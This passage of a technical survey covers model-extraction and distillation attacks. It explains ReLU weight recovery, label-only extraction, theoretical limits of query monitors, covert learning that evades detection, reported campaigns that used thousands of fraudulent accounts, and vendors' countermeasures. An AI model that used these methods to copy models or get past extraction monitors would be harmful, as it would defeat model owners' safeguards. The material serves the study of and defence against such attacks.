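| Photographs like the target's own | 10,000 | Little except the volume |
| Generated images, attacker has no data | 2 million to 20 million | Unnatural images in enormous numbers |

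An attack that uses fewer queries isn't always easier to detect. Generators need more queries than any other source in the table, and they also produce strange images. Among attacks on deep networks, realistic inputs reduce the number of queries and attract less attention, so the trade-off between using fewer queries and avoiding detection mainly affects attackers who lack realistic data.

### What a monitor can guarantee

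In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asks whether any detector of this kind could be proven to work. An observational defence uses only the distribution of a customer's queries. It is complete if ordinary customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops anyone whose queries would let them copy the model.

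A defence with both properties could offer real protection by confining attackers to queries that resemble random inputs. For some hypothesis classes, such as decision trees over bits, nobody knows a fast way to learn from random inputs. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm copies these trees quickly only because it constructs its own inputs.

Karchmer's main result is that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no polynomial-time observational defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

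The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. Someone picks a secret subset of bit positions, say the first and third. For each of many random bit strings, they announce whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the announcements are false. The task is to find the subset. Solving linear equations would reveal it if every announcement were true, but no fast method is known when some are false. Karchmer's proof requires the problem to be hard even for algorithms whose running time is long but less than exponential.

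The theorem builds on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021 partly with drug research in mind. A laboratory that pays a contractor to run its experiments may not want the contractor to learn what it is looking for. Canetti and Karchmer proved, again assuming that learning parity with noise is hard, that parities and decision trees can be learned with queries that look random to any observer with polynomial computing time, including a monitor. The queries and their answers reveal nothing useful to such an observer.

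Monitoring an image classifier may still be useful. Karchmer extends covert learning to other input distributions, but only if the input bits are independent of one another and the target depends on very few of them, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that check customers' identities, change the answers or raise prices.

Whatever the model, a monitor that looks only at inputs cannot tell an attacker from an ordinary customer if the attacker's inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as everyone else's. Even a perfect monitor therefore leaves passive learning possible. Forcing an attacker to learn passively would multiply the number of queries by about 15 for the 64-feature halfspace at 1% error, ignoring constants. The factor would be much smaller for deep networks. K-center saved Pal and colleagues at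 most about a third of their queries, so going back to random selection would increase the count by at most about half. The monitor would hinder attackers more if they had no realistic inputs.

### Charging more for revealing queries

False alarms matter less if the penalty is small. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), by Adam Dziedzic and colleagues, proposes making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The computer can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, but the service can check the solution at once. The computer might have to find a number that a standard scrambling function turns into a string of bits starting with a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts.

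The service sets the difficulty of each puzzle by estimating how much the customer's queries reveal, using tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. Dziedzic and colleagues reported that this increased attackers' computing effort up to 100-fold and regular users' effort at most about twofold. The answers stay correct, and a wrongly suspected customer has to wait but keeps their account.

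An attacker may still be able to tolerate a hundredfold increase in query time. If each query would otherwise take a tenth of a second, 10,000 queries would take about 28 hours on one computer instead of 17 minutes. The method also depends on attack queries revealing more than ordinary ones do, so an attacker who sends typical inputs would face roughly the same delay as other customers.

### Thousands of accounts

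Owners of language models now report copying on a scale far beyond these experiments. They call it distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese firms of collecting over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, more cautiously described them as interactions that Anthropic "judged" to be distillation attempts.

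The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a programmer who uses Claude every day. In another case, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That average is far below the 100 queries PRADA needs before it tests anything. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July.

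PRADA, HODA and SEAT analyze each customer or account separately, so they don't model an attack like this. Anthropic relied largely on links between accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A single prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it looked suspicious when they came from hundreds of accounts and targeted the same narrow skill.

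In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and to share evidence with one another and with cloud providers. Sharing matters because each company sees only its own part of a campaign.

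At least one detail in the advisory doesn't fit its dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. The entry must refer to a later version or have the wrong date.

The accused firms have said little in the published accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The agencies later claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train that model. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation from Anthropic. No independent party has published a count of the exchanges, and the accusers have their own interests. Anthropic's February post, for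 example, uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

### The companies' own results

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed on "early evidence" that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. In a more precise statement quoted by The Straits Times, the company said distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. The figure therefore doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers.

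It also isn't a detection rate, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, and a campaign it missed would appear in neither the old total nor the new one. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will work against new techniques.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has also billed customers for some requests it blocks as suspicious. Like the proof-of-work scheme, this penalises repeated attempts, but it can also charge honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of ordinary requests, fewer than 1,000 in every million would be wrongly blocked. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the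 company says it has also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These rates measure how well the model keeps its reasoning hidden, not how many distillers OpenAI identifies, though the company does report taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

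## Do the bounds reach deep networks and language models?

Anthropic reported distillation campaigns involving over 16 million exchanges, but no theorem establishes whether that is many or few for copying a language model. The most precise bounds are for much simpler targets, such as halfspaces. Researchers have recovered the weights of small deep networks and counted the queries, and they have proved bounds for language models under simplifying assumptions.

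### Where a unit switches on

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a linear function as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the slope of the network's output changes abruptly. An attacker who sees numerical outputs can find where the slope changes and work out the unit's weights from it.

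Suppose the target is f(x) = 1 + 2 max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 6), and the attacker varies x₁ while keeping x₂ at 0. At x₁ = 0 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. At x₁ = 4 the output is 13 and the slope is 6. The lines through these two points with these slopes meet at x₁ = 2. One more query there returns 1, as predicted, so there is probably only one kink between the two points. At the kink, the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by −2 in the x₂ direction, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 3 : −1. If the weights are scaled to 3 and −1, the constant must be −6, because the unit's sum is zero at (2, 0).

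The kink alone doesn't show which side the unit is active on. max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, which is a straight line, so they have identical kinks. In this example, the unit is inactive where the function is flat, but in a larger network other units contribute to the slope on both sides.

Rolnick and Körding (2019) extended this idea to several layers in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. The inputs at which a first-layer unit switches form a flat surface. The surface of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses that of a unit in an earlier layer, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two. They proved that these surfaces determine all the hidden layers' weights, apart from the order and scale of the units, for almost every network in which the surfaces of connected units intersect.

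That theorem puts no limit on the number of queries. For the first layer, Rolnick and Körding expect it to grow in proportion to

(number of inputs) × (total hidden units) × log(first-layer units).

A long random line has a good chance of crossing any given first-layer surface, so a logarithmic number of lines should cross them all. The number of kinks on each line grows with the total number of units, and fitting a surface at each kink takes queries in proportion to the number of inputs. For deeper layers, the query count depends on how the surfaces intersect.

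### Thirty queries per weight

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) presents a faster version of the attack. In the table, 80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, and one output.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
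| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 |

On the smallest network, Rolnick and Körding's method needed about 4.2 million queries, 64 times as many. The last two rows differ only in the number of hidden units. The network with four times as many units took 4.9 times as many queries, whereas strict proportionality would give 4 times as many and Rolnick and Körding's formula gives 5.6. The larger networks seem to need few queries per weight partly because they have a single hidden layer, which makes them the easiest kind to attack.

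Copying the largest network took under an hour and would have cost about $297 at Amazon's old price. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input in the region tested. This copy is far more precise than the copies of image classifiers made by training a substitute. However, the attack requires a service that accepts any input and returns its output to 64-bit precision, and the attacker must know the number of layers and units. Carlini and colleagues say that returning only labels or adding noise would easily stop the attack.

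The 2020 attack was also limited by computing time. To find out on which side each unit is active, it tried every combination for a layer, about a million for 20 units and 10⁷⁷ for 256. This search needed few extra queries but too much computation for wide layers. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a polynomial-time method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million weights.

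### Bends in the decision boundary

If the service returns only labels, most kinks are invisible. The attacker can still detect one where it meets the boundary between two labels, because the boundary bends there. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, turned this into an attack:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
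2. Find a second boundary point nearby and continue in a straight line through both.
3. When the boundary departs from the line, a unit has switched. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend, using one bisection for each input feature.
4. Match bends that come from the same unit. In the first layer, two of them are enough to fix its weights up to scale and sign.

To find the side of a bend on which a unit is active, the attacker follows the boundary away from the bend in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. That distance tends to be shorter on the active side, where the first unit's changing output speeds up changes in later layers. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker makes many and takes the majority result. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

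The 2024 attack recovered 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier label-only attack that recovered 100,000 parameters, but according to Carlini and colleagues, its targets had no more than four hidden units. Networks that take images have many parameters even when they have few units, so the number of units is a better guide to how hard a network is to extract.

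The larger experiment, however, did not carry out the whole attack through queries. The program calculated the boundary's directions from the target's own weights, assumed perfect copies of all earlier layers when attacking each layer, and skipped matching the bends, which would have taken weeks. By a rough calculation, the first shortcut saved about 180 billion queries, which would have cost $18 million at Amazon's old price. With 3,072 inputs and 30 steps per bisection, measuring both directions at one bend takes about 184,000 queries, and the paper's estimate for the matching step implies around a million bends. A polynomial number of queries can therefore still be unaffordable, although a more efficient search might need far fewer.

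The number of queries may not be polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks with 20 layers and looked for units that almost never switch between on and off. The rarest switching probability in a layer fell exponentially with depth. If a unit switches for one random input in a billion, the attacker needs about a billion queries to see it switch once. The attacker can safely leave out a unit that is always off, but missing one that is always on spoils the rest of the copy, because that unit affects every later layer.

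They handle such a unit by working out its effect from the next layer and treating it as always on. The copy is then wrong only on inputs that would have switched the unit off. As with the secret string, going from a nearly perfect copy to an exact one can take exponentially many queries, because the inputs on which the two differ hardly ever occur.

In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presented a complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. It found each unit's sign, meaning the side on which the unit is active, by reusing bends that the attack had already collected, so this step usually took no extra queries. In a separate test on a network with 128 units per layer, 50 bends per unit were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right. The complete attack worked on digit and clothing classifiers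 with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, or at most 96 hidden units in total. The copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but the figure could be different on real images. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also claims to find all the signs in polynomial time.

None of these attacks extends directly to language models, because they require a piecewise linear network and the attention step in a transformer is not piecewise linear.

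### Why halving doesn't carry over

The efficient attacks on halfspaces work because the version space, the set of weights that fit the answers so far, is a single region that an attacker can cut roughly in half with a query. For a deep network, the weights that fit the answers don't form such a region.

For example, two ReLU units with input weights 1 and −1 compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. The centre of the candidates can therefore be a network that fits none of the answers. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ equivalent orderings, so there are many separate regions of good candidates with bad ones in between.

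CAL doesn't need a centre, but it has to check whether any candidate fits a given list of answers. Linear programming does this quickly for halfspaces. For networks, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a list of labelled examples is NP-complete even with three units, though their units output only two values, unlike ReLU units. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the largest difference between two networks' outputs is also NP-hard, even approximately.

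Attackers therefore replace the set of all candidates with a few trained networks, two in DisGUIDE and five in Jindal and colleagues' ensemble. But even when those networks agree about an input, many others that fit the answers might disagree, so the attacker can't check the copy's error without extra queries, as CAL can.

The passive bound of d/ε still applies to deep networks, but it is little help in estimating how many labels it takes to copy a real one. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is typically at least about as large as its number of weights. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so if the same holds for it, a copy with 6.5% disagreement would need on the order of 320 million labels. Oliynyk and colleagues reached that level of disagreement with 45,000. The bound covers the worst case, and there is no theory yet of how much easier real classifiers are to copy.

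### Asking how a text continues

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it has no single correct label to return. Theorists instead use conditional queries, in which the attacker chooses an opening and the model continues it with a random sample or, in a stronger version, returns the probability of every next token. As with a membership query, the attacker can choose any input, even one that no user would write. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 random samples, but only one query in the stronger version.

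Liu and Moitra proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) that conditional queries are enough to copy low-rank language models efficiently. The definition of rank uses a table for each point where the text can be cut. The table has a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. The model has rank r if, in each table, every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows.

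Suppose a model picks one of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and outputs a series of tosses without revealing which coin it picked. A table with a row for each ten-toss opening and a column for each ten-toss continuation has 1,024 rows and over a million entries. Four heads in a row raise the probability of the biased coin from 50% to 91%, and each further toss changes it again. But every row is a mixture of the same two rows, one for each coin, so the table has rank 2. An attacker who knows those two rows only has to find the right mixture for each opening.

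This is L\*'s observation table with probabilities in place of ones and zeros. L\* merges only identical rows, so here it would keep 11, one for each possible number of heads. Allowing mixtures makes the description much shorter. Liu and Moitra choose the basic rows so that no other row needs large weights, which would magnify errors in the estimated probabilities. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the rank, the number of possible tokens and the length of the text.

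Low rank is a strong assumption for a real language model, because such a model can, for example, repeat a password from its prompt. If the password has 40 bits, there are 2⁴⁰ possible openings, and each makes a different continuation almost certain. No row is then a mixture of the others, and the rank is at least 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

### Low rank after taking logarithms

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses a weaker assumption. A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. This paper's table also has a row for every opening, but each column stands for a continuation and one possible next token, and the entry is that token's logit. The logit rank is the rank of this table.

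When a model reliably copies a 40-bit password, each logit depends only on the password bit to be copied next. Forty numbers therefore describe a whole row of the logit matrix, and the logit rank is about 40 instead of a trillion.

The paper proves that an attacker who can choose openings and query the logits that follow can learn any model of approximately low logit rank, with time and queries polynomial in the rank, the number of tokens and the text length. Without queries, the task is believed to be intractable in the worst case, even at logit rank 2, because such a model can encode a noisy parity, and learning noisy parities is the hard problem behind Karchmer's theorem on monitoring.

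In earlier work in 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty built such tables from the logits of several modern language models, using samples of prompts and responses, and found that low-rank tables approximate them well. This is evidence that real models roughly fit the assumption, but the theorem also requires the approximation to be close enough, because its error bound grows with the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. If the bound grew only in proportion to each, then for a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, these factors would multiply to 10¹¹. Guaranteeing a final error of 10% would then require an average approximation error below one in a trillion. The actual bound may well grow faster. The theorem shows that copying such models is not exponentially hard, but it doesn't establish whether 16 million exchanges are enough to distill one.

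The attacker also needs the logits. A service that returns only text answers the weaker kind of conditional query, which this theorem doesn't cover.

### Choosing prompts for a student

In practice, people distill a model by training a student model on a teacher's answers and hoping that the student generalizes. Choosing prompts carefully might reduce the number of answers needed, and several recent papers compare rules for selecting prompts with random choice. Most of these papers use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token.

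*Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) compares eight ways of choosing mathematics prompts for a student model with 1.5 billion parameters. One chooses uniformly at random, another takes the prompts that the student most often gets wrong, and a third is essentially k-center, starting from the most typical prompt. For a random choice of 8 prompts out of 384, the paper uses three different draws, which is sensible because one lucky prompt could affect the result.

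*Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (2026) separates the choice of prompt from the choice of answer. With the teacher reading only 5% of the material, it compares random failed answers from all prompts with random failed answers from prompts that the student sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Filtering prompts this way resembles uncertainty sampling. With eight attempts per prompt, a prompt that the student solves half the time passes the filter 99% of the time, while one solved 5% of the time passes only 34%.

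The costs in *BAS-OPD* (2026) show why the number of queries is a poor measure of price here. Each selection rule could make 6,216 of the 24,864 possible teacher calls.

| Rule | Teacher calls | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6,216 | 569,674 |
| Entropy | 6,216 | 599,321 |
| Learned | 6,216 | 342,089 |

The learned rule used 40% fewer tokens than random choice for the same number of calls, and choosing by entropy used 5% more. Language-model services usually charge by the token, so an attacker could save money without making fewer queries. The paper also reports that selection within a budget improves average accuracy on seven visual benchmarks, but its comparison of accuracy and cost uses a single random seed.

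These comparisons are only indirect evidence about extraction, because the developers control the teacher and can have it score the student's own words, whereas a distiller usually gets only text. *BRIDGE* (2025) is closer to the distiller's position. It treats a limited number of teacher queries as an active-learning problem, groups the available prompts by meaning, and picks ones that are both difficult and varied. It then queries the teacher once per prompt for a written explanation and answer. It is still unknown whether such a rule would save a distiller a tenth of the queries or nine tenths. The bounds for low-rank models don't settle this, because training a student this way doesn't use the algorithms those bounds cover.
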